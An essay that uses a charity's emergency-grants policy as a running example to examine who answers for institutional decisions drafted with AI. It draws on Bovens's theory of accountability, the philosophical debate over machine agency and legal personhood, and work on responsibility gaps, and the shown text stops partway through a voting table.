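# Human accountability for AI-assisted institutional decisions

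## What accountability is and how an institution makes a decision

Companies, councils, ministries, universities and charities now use artificial intelligence (AI) to research, summarise and draft the policies they adopt. Human accountability for AI-assisted decisions is the principle that the people who adopt a policy answer for it, however much of it the AI wrote. Most law and official guidance follows this principle, treating the AI as a tool and holding the organisation and its governing body accountable. The governing body is the group with final authority over the organisation's policy, such as a board of directors, a council or a board of trustees.

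The matter is less settled inside organisations. Moore (2026), in *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before*, reported IBM research in which British firms disagreed about who is responsible for AI. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, found studies that variously identified the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board as responsible. Some of this disagreement is probably about words, since blaming a person, calling them to account and holding them liable are different acts and may apply to different people.

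### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word "accountability" had become a "dustbin filled with good intentions", a term of praise for any institution that behaves well. He tried to give it a narrower meaning, precise enough to test. He defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor may be a single official or a whole organisation. The forum is the person or body that receives the account, such as a minister, a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has an obligation to the forum. This obligation is often formal, like an agency's duty to report to its supervisor, but it can also be a matter of custom, as with a press conference.

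The actor first tells the forum what it did and, particularly after a failure, explains why. The forum then asks whether the information is adequate and whether the conduct was legitimate. It passes judgement, for example by approving the annual accounts or condemning a policy. Finally, the actor may face consequences.

Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences, even if the forum never imposes any, distinguishes someone who has to answer from someone who volunteers information. He avoids the word "sanction" because many ombudsmen secure redress without the power to formally punish anyone, and because forums sometimes reward the people they examine. A consequence can be a fine, a court order, a resignation, a veto of the decision, or the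 loss of a public reputation.

The definition excludes transparency, control and consultation, which are often called accountability. A university that publishes its policy on AI is being transparent, which will help any body that later wants to question it, but if no such body exists the university is not yet accountable. Orders, budgets and incentives control conduct without anybody having to explain anything. Similarly, an engineer who can switch off or rewrite a program controls it but has not held it to account. Consultation feeds views into a decision beforehand, whereas accountability comes mainly afterwards, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also says. Accountability does have effects in advance, because officials who expect hostile questions adjust their policies to meet them.

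One decision may have to satisfy several forums, such as elected representatives, courts, auditors, professional bodies and interest groups, each with its own criteria. This is the problem of many eyes. A forum also often cannot tell who did what, because many people work on a policy and those who started it may have left before it fails. This is the problem of many hands, and Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. The forum can hold the organisation to account as a legal body, begin with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for the whole organisation, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers individual judgement the fairest. Making one member answer for all suits only special cases, such as small collegiate bodies, and a board of trustees appears to be one.

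An AI draft is a text, summary or recommendation that an AI system wrote wholly or mostly and that people then use in making a decision. Using one makes accountability harder to trace because it adds a contributor, the AI system, that no court or parliament currently calls to account.

### Responsibility and liability

Responsibility means that an act or outcome properly belongs to someone, whether or not anyone asks about it. Liability is a legal duty to pay, repair or suffer punishment, and it can exist without moral fault.

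*It's your decision*, guidance from the Charity Commission for England and Wales, includes a case that shows how responsibility and liability differ from accountability. Some trustees were selling surplus land. They accepted the second-highest offer because they disliked the highest bidder, and the charity lost money. The trustees are responsible for the loss because their prejudice caused it, and they would be responsible even if nobody found out. They are accountable because the regulator can ask them to justify the sale and act on their answer. They may also be liable, since trustees who act in bad faith might have to repay what the charity lost.

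Suppose that one trustee had argued for the higher bid, lost the vote and asked for the minutes to show it. On most moral views, the loss is not that trustee's doing. Yet the Charity Commission warns that a dissenter can still be jointly responsible, though this is likely to matter only if a third party has a grievance against the charity. The Commission is using "responsible" to mean something closer to liable.

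The OECD's AI principle *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* makes similar distinctions. In it, liability concerns adverse legal implications, and responsibility can refer to a causal link between an actor and an outcome. Accountability is an expectation that organisations will keep their AI systems working properly and will demonstrate it, for instance by documenting key decisions or allowing audits. This is wider than Bovens's relation and in one way weaker, because it does not depend on any particular body having the power to question and judge. Bovens later argued that separating the broad sense from the institutional one would clear up some of the confusion. The institutional sense is more useful for tracing a decision because applying it requires an inquirer to identify the actor, the forum and the moment at which the actor acted.

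### One policy, from commissioning to challenge

Suppose a charity's trustees ask its director to draft a policy on who may receive emergency grants. The law limits what they can ask for, because the policy must fall within the charity's objects and the trustees' powers. The director might already use AI at this stage, by asking a chatbot what such a policy should cover.

Staff then gather evidence. Trustees have to be "sufficiently informed", and the Charity Commission says that what is sufficient depends on the decision's cost, complexity, urgency and reach, and on any controversy around it. They may take advice, but they should do what they can to ensure that the adviser is competent and has accurate information. They may also consult the people the policy will affect, who should understand that the trustees will make the final decision. Much of this work is reading and summarising, and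 AI can search for comparable policies or reduce two hundred consultation replies to a page.

An officer or a consultant used to write the text of a proposal. Now an AI system can write it from a short instruction, and an officer edits the result. Trustees then review the proposal. They should exercise independent judgement, question the proposal and consider alternatives, and those who simply defer to one person's opinion are failing in their duties. A trustee may also use AI during review, by asking it to summarise a long board paper instead of reading the paper.

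The trustees then decide whether to adopt the text, normally by voting at a properly called meeting under the quorum and majority rules in the charity's governing document. Only adoption gives the text its force. Until then it is a proposal, whoever or whatever wrote it, and the trustees may amend or reject it. Once adopted, it binds the trustees who opposed it, and a trustee who missed the meeting shares responsibility for it. A board may instead delegate, which means giving someone else the power to decide. Trustees can delegate to staff or a sub-committee if the reporting lines are clear, and some charities let the chair take urgent decisions within agreed policy. The text must still be adopted, but by whoever holds the delegated power. A board that only relies on advice keeps the power to decide.

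Next, the minutes should let a later reader understand the issues, the decision and the reasons for it, including where the advice came from and which options the trustees explored. AI may well draft the minutes too. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal about the companies that build the most advanced AI, recommends that the record list separately who supplied the evidence, who challenged it and who decided. Listing them separately is just as useful for a charity, where one person may do all the research and have no vote.

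A family that the policy excluded may complain months later. The courts and the Charity Commission ask whether the decision was one that a reasonable trustee body could have made, given what the trustees could have known at the time, and whether the process was proper. The decision need not have been the best one. If the process was improper, the decision may be invalid and the trustees may be personally liable. They are likely to be protected if they considered and acted on appropriate advice.

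Whether an AI draft is appropriate advice depends on what the trustees do with it. The Charity Commission's *Charities and artificial intelligence* (2024) warns that trustees may breach their duties if they take a critical decision solely on AI-generated advice, without reasonable independent checks.

So AI can enter at every stage before the vote and in the minutes after it, and the board may not have arranged any of this. Civil Society's *Charity sector risks public trust as AI use outpaces governance, report warns* describes a survey in which only 2% of charities reported using AI at a strategic level. The underlying report concluded that adoption was coming from the ground up rather than from board decisions. If that is right, AI will often reach a governing body through papers that staff have prepared. For public bodies, Gualdi and Cordella (2021) argued in *Artificial intelligence and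 decision-making* that AI changes both the decision process and accountability for it, drawing on controversial systems in American criminal justice and British visa processing. This is compatible with the legal point, because a draft can greatly influence a vote and still have no legal force without it.

### The page attributed to IBM

The shortest argument for leaving adoption to humans appears on a much-quoted page, supposedly from a 1979 IBM training course. It is that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

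There is little evidence for the page's origin. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) collected what people know in *A computer can never be held accountable*. The image seems to have first appeared online in February 2017, in a tweet by @bumblebike, who said it came from internal training. Somebody had found the page among their father's work documents, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. When Jonty Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archives, an archivist replied that several searches had failed to find it. This is only weak evidence against the page's authenticity, since IBM branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived.

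IBM's website now carries the line in Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, which credits it to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no further source, so the credit adds little to the evidence from the photograph. Davies (2025), in *Beyond Accountability?*, more carefully calls the slogan widely attributed but hard to track down.

In a Hacker News discussion with the same title as Willison's post, *A computer can never be held accountable* (2025), readers also deciphered some text showing through the paper. In their tentative transcription, a computer has whatever authority its social environment grants it, a responsibility to perform as the programmer directed, and no accountability. If they read it correctly, the page's writer already distinguished the duty to do a task from the duty to answer for it.

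This worry is older than the IBM page. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) describes an article in which Burck told businesses not to "abdicate responsibility to the neat, clean, consistent judgements of the machine". Burck's reason was commercial, since doing so would leave a company exposed to smarter competitors. The argument on the IBM page does not depend on the machine judging badly.

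As it stands, that argument is incomplete. Its premise is about what computers cannot do, its conclusion is about what organisations must not let them do, and an unstated premise has to connect the two:

1. A computer can never be held accountable.
2. Whoever makes a management decision must be able to answer for it. (Unstated.)
3. Therefore a computer must never make a management decision.

The second line makes the argument valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject a premise. They can ask whether a machine could ever answer for its acts, or whether a decider must be answerable even when a machine would judge better. Someone who accepts the argument may still find that it covers less than they expected. One commenter in *A computer can never be held accountable* pointed out that a "management decision" differs from the decisions an hourly employee or a program makes by following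 a prepared checklist.

People have drawn two rules from the page. The first, a literal reading, is that no machine may make a management decision. The Charity Commission takes this position when it tells trustees not to delegate decision-making to AI. The second is that managers are responsible for what machines decide. An anonymous blog post, *On the Paradox of Computational Accountability*, rewrites the page's conclusion as "all computer decisions are management decisions", which concedes that machines already make decisions. The Fundraising Regulator's guidance likewise tells British charities that they are responsible and accountable for their use of AI. The law firm Withers' *Fundraising Regulator issues guidance for use of artificial intelligence in fundraising* (2026) notes that this extends to outputs that third parties generate.

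The attribution rule needs different premises from the ban. It requires somebody to be answerable, though not necessarily the decider. It also requires managers to be the right people to hold answerable, which is not obvious. Bonderud discusses a fatal crash in 2024 involving a Tesla in self-driving mode, and finds a case for blaming the driver, the manufacturer, the safety regulator or the people who created the software. Guy Pearce, a consultant whom Bonderud interviewed, warned that when accountability is shared, often nobody is held accountable.

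The two rules give different answers about automation. Suppose the charity's software refuses grant applications without anyone looking at them, and these refusals are important enough to count as management decisions. The ban forbids this however willing the trustees are to answer for it, while the attribution rule permits it and makes every refusal the trustees' own. If the trustees debate an AI draft of a policy, amend it and adopt it, they comply with both rules. If they approve the draft without reading it, the policy is still theirs under the attribution rule, but whether they have broken the ban depends on whether approving a text unread counts as making a decision.

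## What separates a tool from an agent that can answer for its acts

The argument on the page attributed to IBM starts from the premise that a computer can never be held accountable. People often defend this premise by saying that a computer is a tool, something people use for their own purposes and that does not answer for the result. An agent, in the philosophical sense, pursues goals by its own choices. In law, an agent can be a person with authority to act for someone else. In the software industry, an AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, and calling it an agent does not imply that it has moral or legal responsibility.

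A fox pursues goals, but no one asks it to justify its behaviour, so pursuing goals is not enough to make something answerable. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* separates agency from moral agency, which it ties to accountability for one's behaviour under moral standards. A machine might therefore be more than a tool and still be unable to answer for what it does.

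### The instrumental view

On the instrumental view, a machine's acts are its user's acts. A clerk who emails a libellous letter has published it, and the computer has only made publishing faster. Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006) describes a tribesman who picks up a stick and throws it at an animal. The stick becomes a tool because it serves his purpose, but he is the one hunting. On this view, a charity director who has a chatbot write the policy on emergency grants has written it with an unusually capable tool.

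On this view, there is always someone who can be asked to answer for a decision, but the user's part in it can become very small. Mejia (2025) argues in *Persona Ex Machina* that the more autonomous machines become, the less we can attribute their actions to owners and users. Suppose the director only tells an AI agent to improve the grants policy, and the agent chooses which other charities to compare, which complaints to read and which rules to change. The director started the work and may well be answerable for it, but it would be odd to say the director chose those comparisons.

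### Floridi and Sanders against Johnson

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, offer a definition of agency that does not require a mind. An agent has three properties:

- Interactivity: it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- Autonomy: it can change its state without a stimulus.
- Adaptability: it can change the rules by which its state changes.

Whether something has these properties depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features an observer chooses to look at. The director's AI agent is interactive because it acts on instructions, and autonomous because it keeps working between them. If it keeps notes on the drafts the director rejected and writes differently next time, it is also adaptable. An engineer looking at its code might see only a fixed program with a fixed procedure for updating its notes, and at that level the system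 would not be adaptable, though it still would be at the director's level.

Floridi and Sanders treat morality as a threshold on the features under observation. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it, and it needs no free will, mental states or responsibility to be either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains this with their comparison to dogs. A dog can save a life or damage property, so it is a source of moral actions, but people do not generally hold dogs morally responsible. Floridi and Sanders would still call the dog accountable, since people can correct or punish it, and they would say the same of software that engineers can modify or delete. They think this frees people from having to find a guilty human in every case.

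Deleting a program that wrote a discriminatory policy is only control in Bovens's terms. It stops the program from writing another, but gives the families who lost their grants no explanation.

Johnson agrees that computers matter morally but denies that they are moral agents. She takes five conditions for action from the standard philosophical account. The agent must have internal mental states, including an "intending to act"; it must do something outwardly; the internal states must cause what it does; the behaviour must have an effect; and the effect must fall on someone whom it can harm or help. Johnson accepts that computers plausibly meet every condition except the first. For example, a program's internal states can cause a signal that turns off a life support machine. On her account, computers lack the intending to act. If two men have the same beliefs and desires about a woman, and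 a gun within reach, but only one shoots, the difference is that he has formed an intending to act, which comes from his freedom.

Freedom is the weakest part of this argument. Johnson calls it somewhat mysterious and grants that some computers may be non-deterministic. She answers that nobody can know whether their non-determinism resembles the human kind in the way that matters. But this shows at most that there are no good grounds for calling computers moral agents, not that they can never be moral agents.

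Johnson's account of how people and artefacts act together is more persuasive, because it does not depend on what freedom is. She argues that whenever a computer does something, the designer, the artefact and the user all contribute. A landmine can kill a child years after a war, when nobody is operating it. Yet its explosion is not a natural event like a rockfall, because a designer made it respond to any sufficient weight and soldiers put it in that field. Johnson extends this to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them and learns better methods as it goes. The designer and the user may not know exactly what it does. In her view, they acted riskily by releasing something they did not fully understand, and the act is not the program's alone.

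The disagreement is partly verbal, since Floridi and Sanders do not require the mental states that Johnson says computers lack. They also disagree with Johnson on the practical question of where investigators should look. Floridi and Sanders want to be able to deal with a faulty system directly when its complexity makes it too hard to divide responsibility among humans. Johnson worries that calling the system an agent will draw attention away from the people who built and deployed it. Johnson's worry seems more pressing when a board has adopted the policy in question, because the board is easy to find and correcting the software does not correct the policy.

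### "Tool" as a description and as a decision

Someone who calls an AI system a tool may be describing it as something that does what its user directs and makes no significant choices. They may also be stating a decision to look to people for explanation and redress, whatever the system does. That decision can stand even if the description is false.

AI agents are hard to describe as tools. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) defines an intentional agent as an entity that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and can act on its environment to pursue those goals. An AI agent that notices a missing budget figure, searches for it and then finishes the report easily fits this definition. The definition is broad enough that List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, allows that even a thermostat can fit it, and he later suggested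 that some weaker AI systems might be best viewed as advanced tools. But systems that work through long tasks with little supervision are not weak in this sense.

In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) think lawmakers misclassify advanced AI when they regulate it as a tool. They would treat some systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They point to systems that screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and execute trades with minimal human involvement. However, they describe this as a functional claim that does not attribute personhood to AI. The claim concerns how much influence the systems have and leaves open who should answer for it.

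Holding people accountable for what an AI system does never depended wholly on describing the system as a tool. An employee is a full agent, and employers are still often liable for what employees do at work. A dog is not a tool either, but its owner may have to pay when it bites someone. A referee whom List quotes suggests that the law could treat AI similarly, by making those who deploy a system vicariously liable, meaning liable for another's act, when it acts unreasonably in advancing their purposes. This arrangement could apply even if the system has goals. The AI researcher Joanna Bryson goes further in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. She defines a moral agent as something that a society deems responsible for its actions, and argues that people can choose both what capacities to build into systems and what status to give them.

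Many scholars already write as if the two claims were separate. In *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?*, Poudyal (2026) analysed 366 titles and abstracts about generative AI in higher education. AI was the most frequently named actor, with 2,050 mentions, and most of the verbs associated with it were verbs of action. No sentence explicitly described AI as responsible for anything, and the only one that explicitly linked AI with accountability denied that AI was accountable. The counts come from word lists and cover abstracts in one field, so they are weak evidence of anyone's considered view, but they suggest that people find it natural to describe AI as acting without treating it as answerable.

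A society's decision to hold people responsible for an AI's work still needs a defence, since a society could also unjustly hold weather forecasters responsible for storms. Holding people responsible is fair only if they had some real say in whether and how to use the AI. Some philosophers think that very autonomous machines will create responsibility gaps, where a harm seems to call for someone to be responsible but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Responsibility is easier to assign when a board adopts an AI draft, because adopting it is the board's own act whether or not the board controlled the drafting.

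### Four reasons for thinking that an AI cannot answer

One objection to holding an AI accountable is that it has nothing to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Sparrow and Asaro with one version, that computers cannot suffer and so nobody can punish them. But courts regularly fine companies, which cannot suffer either, so the argument as it stands proves too much. A fine can compensate a victim whatever the payer feels. It can also deter if the payer changes its conduct to avoid losing money, and a goal-directed machine with a budget might do that without feeling anything. Suffering seems to matter mainly for punishment as something a wrongdoer deserves, which Bovens's relation does not require.

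But Bovens requires a possible consequence, and the chatbot that drafted the grants policy has no money or post for the Charity Commission to threaten. That is a good reason to say that today's drafting systems cannot answer for their acts, though it depends on how people have arranged the systems' affairs, which they could change.

It is also often unclear what a sanction against an AI would apply to. A charity that cancels its subscription after a bad draft has not penalised the model, which goes on serving other customers. If a court ordered the deletion of one copy, identical copies could keep running elsewhere. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing property addressability, which means that people can identify an entity, communicate with it and subject it to consequences. Companies are abstractions, but the law made them addressable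 through registration, designated agents and headquarters. Leibo and colleagues think registration or a cryptographic identity could do the same for an AI.

Their precedent for sanctions is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it if the owners do not appear and satisfy the claim. A court might similarly seize an AI's operating capital or "arrest" its software. But arresting a ship puts pressure on its owners, who usually want it back, so the precedent is less helpful for an AI that has funds and no owner. A court could seize the funds and the claimant might get paid, but there might be nobody whose conduct the seizure would change.

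Accountability also requires an explanation, and an AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its output. List borrows from the philosopher Philip Pettit the idea of a "conversable" entity, one that can respond to others' reasons and justify itself to them. Writing in 2021, List did not claim that truly conversable AI existed. Chatbots now at least appear to qualify, because they defend their drafts fluently and revise them under criticism. But when a language model explains why its draft excludes students from the grants, it is generating more text, which may be sensible and even persuasive without describing the process that led to the exclusion.

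People can also misstate their reasons. The trustees who turned down the highest bid for the charity's land because they disliked the bidder could have told the regulator that they doubted the bidder's finances. The regulator could then have checked that claim against emails, minutes and other trustees' recollections. Engineers may be able to supply comparable evidence about machines. List discusses an "ethical black box", proposed by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka, which would record a system's sensor data and internal status so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions after an accident. The record would help investigators explain what the system did, though that is not quite the same as the system explaining itself.

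So a forum has serious reason to distrust what an AI says about itself, because the reasons an AI gives are unreliable. This does not show that no AI could ever give an honest account. The unreliability also matters less when the forum asks whether a policy is justified than when it asks how someone came to write it, because the forum can judge a justification on its merits.

Finally, an AI holds no office. A trustee has legal duties and a regulator that can ask about them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Sullins makes holding a position of responsibility one of his conditions for moral agency in robots. A robot could meet it by doing a nurse's job and understanding its duties within the health care system. But people confer offices, so a legislature could create one for an AI, although some statutes now require company directors to be human. The lack of an office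 explains why nobody asks the chatbot to justify the charity's policy, but it is not a reason against appointing the chatbot. Denying an AI an office because it cannot answer for its acts would be circular if it cannot answer because it has no office.

These reasons support the claim that the systems institutions now use for drafting cannot be accountable in Bovens's sense. They do not establish the "never" in the IBM premise, but a board deciding what to do with an AI draft today needs only the narrower claim.

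### Corporations are not human either

Corporations are legally answerable for their acts although they are not human, and this is the main objection to the claim that a machine could never be. List and Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents over and above their members. Social scientists cannot adequately explain the behaviour of firms and states without ascribing goals and beliefs to them. If we have to ascribe a property to something to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. A firm therefore qualifies as an agent, while a crowd of pedestrians does not.

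A group's judgement can differ from what most of its members think, which challenges the philosopher Anthony Quinton's objection that talk of a group's attitudes is only an indirect way of talking about its members' attitudes. Suppose three trustees are considering a grant, which their policy allows only if the applicant is eligible and the fund has enough money.

| | Is the applicant eligible? | Is there enough money? | Should the charity pay? |
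|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trustee B | Yes | No | No |
| Trustee C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the board votes on each condition and then applies its policy, it pays a grant that two of its three members oppose. Formal results that List cites show more generally that a group cannot always take its view on each question from its members' views on that question and still be rational as a whole.

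To be responsible, List argues, an agent must also be able to make normative judgements and respond to them, have the information it needs to do so, and control its choices. He thinks well-organised companies can meet these conditions, since they have procedures for judging what is permissible and outsiders can challenge them with reasons. To show what goes wrong when the law ignores this, he cites the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no individual bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this shortfall in responsibility.

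List sees no reason in principle why electronic hardware should prevent an AI from meeting the same conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hakli and Mäkelä disagree, arguing that engineering and programming undermine the autonomy that moral agency requires. List draws an analogy with parents, who shape their children but do not normally answer for what those children do as adults. Hakli and Mäkelä are at least consistent, because they also deny that collectives are morally responsible.

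The analogy with corporations is weaker for accountability than for agency. List acknowledges that groups consist of people, whereas AI systems typically have only a causal connection to the people who design and operate them. When a regulator questions a company, a person answers. When the company pays a fine, shareholders lose money and managers may lose their jobs, so the prospect of a fine gives them a reason to change how the company behaves. List replies that a company needs to be conversable at the corporate level, by whatever means, and that a machine might achieve this through a different mechanism. That may be true of future machines, but the fact that companies full of people can answer for themselves is little evidence that any existing machine could do so without people.

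List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to bear responsibility or its legal representatives take on full responsibility for it. Otherwise, people could escape liability by saying "the algorithm did it". *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List's article, objects that requiring AI to be moral is too onerous, given the technical challenges and the other ways to check an AI's quality. It also argues that transferring liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only where holding the group responsible is already independently justified. If so, a governing body that adopts an AI draft hardly needs a transfer, because adopting the text already justifies holding the body responsible.

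### Proposals for legal personhood

A legislature could make an AI answerable in law without deciding whether it is a moral agent. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two leading theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is a subject of legal rights or duties, so almost anything could be one, and corporations, ships and municipalities already are. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of specific rights and duties, such as fundamental rights or the capacity to be liable. In 2017 a European Parliament report, which List quotes, recommended exploring a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused.

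Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, treat personhood as a set of rights and duties that societies can assign separately. An AI could be liable to sanctions and able to make contracts without having a vote, and without anyone settling whether it is conscious. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to improve governance where Māori and state law met, without claiming that the river was conscious. Leibo and colleagues base their main argument for giving an AI duties on a system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. If it then harms somebody, there may be no living person to sue.

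Opponents of electronic personhood reply that it could shield the people behind the machine. Someone with a legally risky project could have a machine carry it out, then keep the profits while the machine faces the lawsuits. Courts can sometimes hold a company's owners liable for its acts, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but they do so cautiously and only where a legal rule permits it.

The failure of the International Tin Council illustrates the danger. A group of states created the Council as a separate legal person, and it ran up debts trading in tin. When the price of tin collapsed, the Council could not pay. Its creditors sued the member states, but the House of Lords found no rule in English or international law that made the states liable.

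A machine could be an even worse defendant. The states behind the Council could have chosen to pay, but an ownerless machine might have nobody even to represent it in court. Once claimants had emptied its account, it would have nothing left to answer with, whereas a bankrupt person can still apologise or go to prison.

Leibo and colleagues are mainly concerned with machines whose owners nobody can find, while the shield objection concerns owners who want to escape liability. A law written for ownerless machines could produce more of them if owners could avoid liability by abandoning their machines. Personhood would be safer if the people who released the machine stayed liable alongside it, but then most of the compensation would probably come from them, and the machine's personhood would add little.

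Idaho passed a law in 2022 that forbids granting personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. The sponsor of Utah's bill said it limited personhood to human beings, yet corporations remain legal persons in both states. Liebman takes this as a sign that disputes about personhood are really political and ethical disputes about who should matter. He also cites an article by Linda Halsey, who wants Idaho to repeal the AI provision because it conflicts with the legal personhood of companies that operate through AI.

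Making an AI system a legal person would not solve any problem for an institution that uses it to draft policies. A charity's trustees, for example, can already answer for a policy because they are identifiable, hold office and adopted the text. If the system were also a legal person, the trustees and the software vendor could both blame it. A family that lost its grant under the policy could sue the system too, but would probably not get a better explanation or more money.

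## Why responsibility stays with the organisation, and whether any is left unassigned

A charity's trustees can answer for a policy that a chatbot drafted without necessarily being to blame if it does harm. Suppose the emergency grants policy contains a clause excluding students, which nobody on the board wanted, and a student loses her room as a result. Somebody owes her an explanation and perhaps money. Whether anybody deserves blame is a separate question, and most of the philosophical dispute about AI and responsibility is about blame.

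### The grounds for holding leaders responsible

The trustees chose to use the system and set its task. They could have checked its output or refused it. Only they had the authority to adopt the text, and they can now change the policy and help the student. Some of these grounds for holding them responsible support blame, while others support only a duty to explain and repair, though people often treat them as the same. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) similarly distinguishes blame from "moral liability for damages", a moral duty to compensate someone for harm one has caused. He leaves open that it might be fair to make people pay even if they are blameless.

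The strongest reason to blame the trustees is that they could have checked the draft or refused it. If they had a four-page draft for a week and nobody read the eligibility clause, the exclusion is their fault in the ordinary sense. This reason is weaker when they had less chance to check or refuse, and an organisation can easily end up blaming reviewers for what they could not control.

A director can be blamed for setting the task if the instruction was careless. For example, telling a chatbot to cut spending by a fifth, without saying who must stay eligible, could easily lead it to exclude a group such as students. Choosing a system known to invent rules is also careless. If the system was suitable, choosing it gives the charity only a duty to explain and probably to compensate, because the charity saved staff time and put the risk on its applicants.

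Because the trustees had the authority to adopt the text, they have a duty to explain it even if nobody was at fault. Trustees who read the draft carefully, took advice and missed the problem still made the clause the charity's policy. Trustees can also repair the harm without having had any part in causing it. Those who joined the board a year after the vote deserve no blame for the exclusion, but they can now remove it, so they owe the student an answer.

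### Matthias and machines that learn

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) began the philosophical debate about responsibility gaps. Matthias holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. This gives clear answers for ordinary machines. Someone who burns down their house with a normal candle is responsible, because they knew what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. An operating manual, even an unwritten one, transfers control to the operator by making the device predictable.

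Machines that learn during use are not predictable in this way. Matthias imagines an elevator that keeps adapting to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It learns by trial and error, so even a better programmer could not have prevented its occasional mistakes. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be fairly held responsible for what they do. Society must either give the machines up, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

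Chatbots are unpredictable too, whether or not they learn during use. Neither the developer nor the director who writes the prompt can predict how the grants policy will read. But the elevator's mistake affected the executive directly, while a draft affects applicants only after a board adopts it. Matthias sets cases like this aside in a footnote about a machine that diagnoses lung cancer. A human expert could verify the diagnoses and assume responsibility for them, which he calls the "trivial solution". He rejects it only because the machine is meant for places without experts.

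A charity has a board, so Matthias's argument applies to its policies only if the trustees cannot verify the draft. He thinks supervision is impossible when a machine has better information than its supervisor or works too fast to follow. Trustees could be in that position if the draft relied on an analysis of ten thousand past applications that none of them could repeat, but they could still refuse to adopt the draft.

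### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) think that Matthias described only one of several problems. They call the one he described the culpability gap, in which a wrongful harm occurs but everybody involved has a legitimate excuse. After a crash involving an automated car, for example, the driver, the carmaker, the software companies and the regulator may all be able to say they could not have predicted it.

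A moral accountability gap arises when people cannot explain their own conduct to each other, as when a doctor relies on a system's diagnosis but cannot tell the patient why the system reached it. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain a decision to a forum of the kind Bovens describes. This can happen because discretion has moved from case officers to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors and whom the public rarely sees. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or are unable or unmotivated to fulfil it.

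For policy drafts, the problem is more likely to be explaining the policy than deciding who is culpable. If the student asks why the policy excludes her, the trustees may not know, because the clause came from the chatbot and they never discussed it. The regulator can still question them, and having no answer hardly excuses them. A doctor may have good evidence that a diagnostic system is accurate without understanding how it works, but a clause in a grants policy needs a reason connected to the charity's purposes. Trustees can look for that reason without knowing anything about neural networks, and if they cannot find one they should not adopt the clause.

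The active responsibility gap could arise much earlier, for instance if the director assumes that the vendor has tested the system for unfair exclusions while the vendor assumes that its customers do this. No harm has happened yet, so nobody is to blame, but the board could easily close the gap by deciding who is responsible for the testing.

### Many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies produced culpability gaps before AI, through the problem of many hands. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, argued that blaming either the people at the top or the whole group distorts the idea of responsibility. Like Bovens, he preferred to judge individuals, by asking whether each official helped to cause the outcome and acted voluntarily.

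Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that individual responsibility is easier to assign when investigators describe the failure narrowly. Perhaps no individual caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but particular people may have skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Executives also cannot excuse themselves by saying that they did not foresee a subordinate's exact mistake if mistakes of that type are common. Similarly, a director could not have known that a particular footnote in an AI draft would cite a source that does not exist, but should know that chatbots fabricate citations.

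Thompson concedes that the harm can still exceed what individuals are to blame for. He proposes naming overseers in advance and giving them a duty to monitor how the organisation works and correct its defects, so that everybody knows whom to blame if they neglect it. He criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals and diagnosing a general "failure of imagination", which gave reformers little idea of whose job to change. A charity could follow his proposal by making one trustee the overseer of AI drafting. This would not help the student who has already lost her room, but it might protect other students in future.

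A group can even reach a decision that none of its members supports. In the earlier example, three trustees voted on two conditions and so approved a grant that two of them opposed. With three conditions, all three can oppose the outcome. Suppose the trustees agree to adopt an AI draft only if it is lawful, affordable and fair.

| | Is it lawful? | Is it affordable? | Is it fair? | Should the board adopt it? |
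|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
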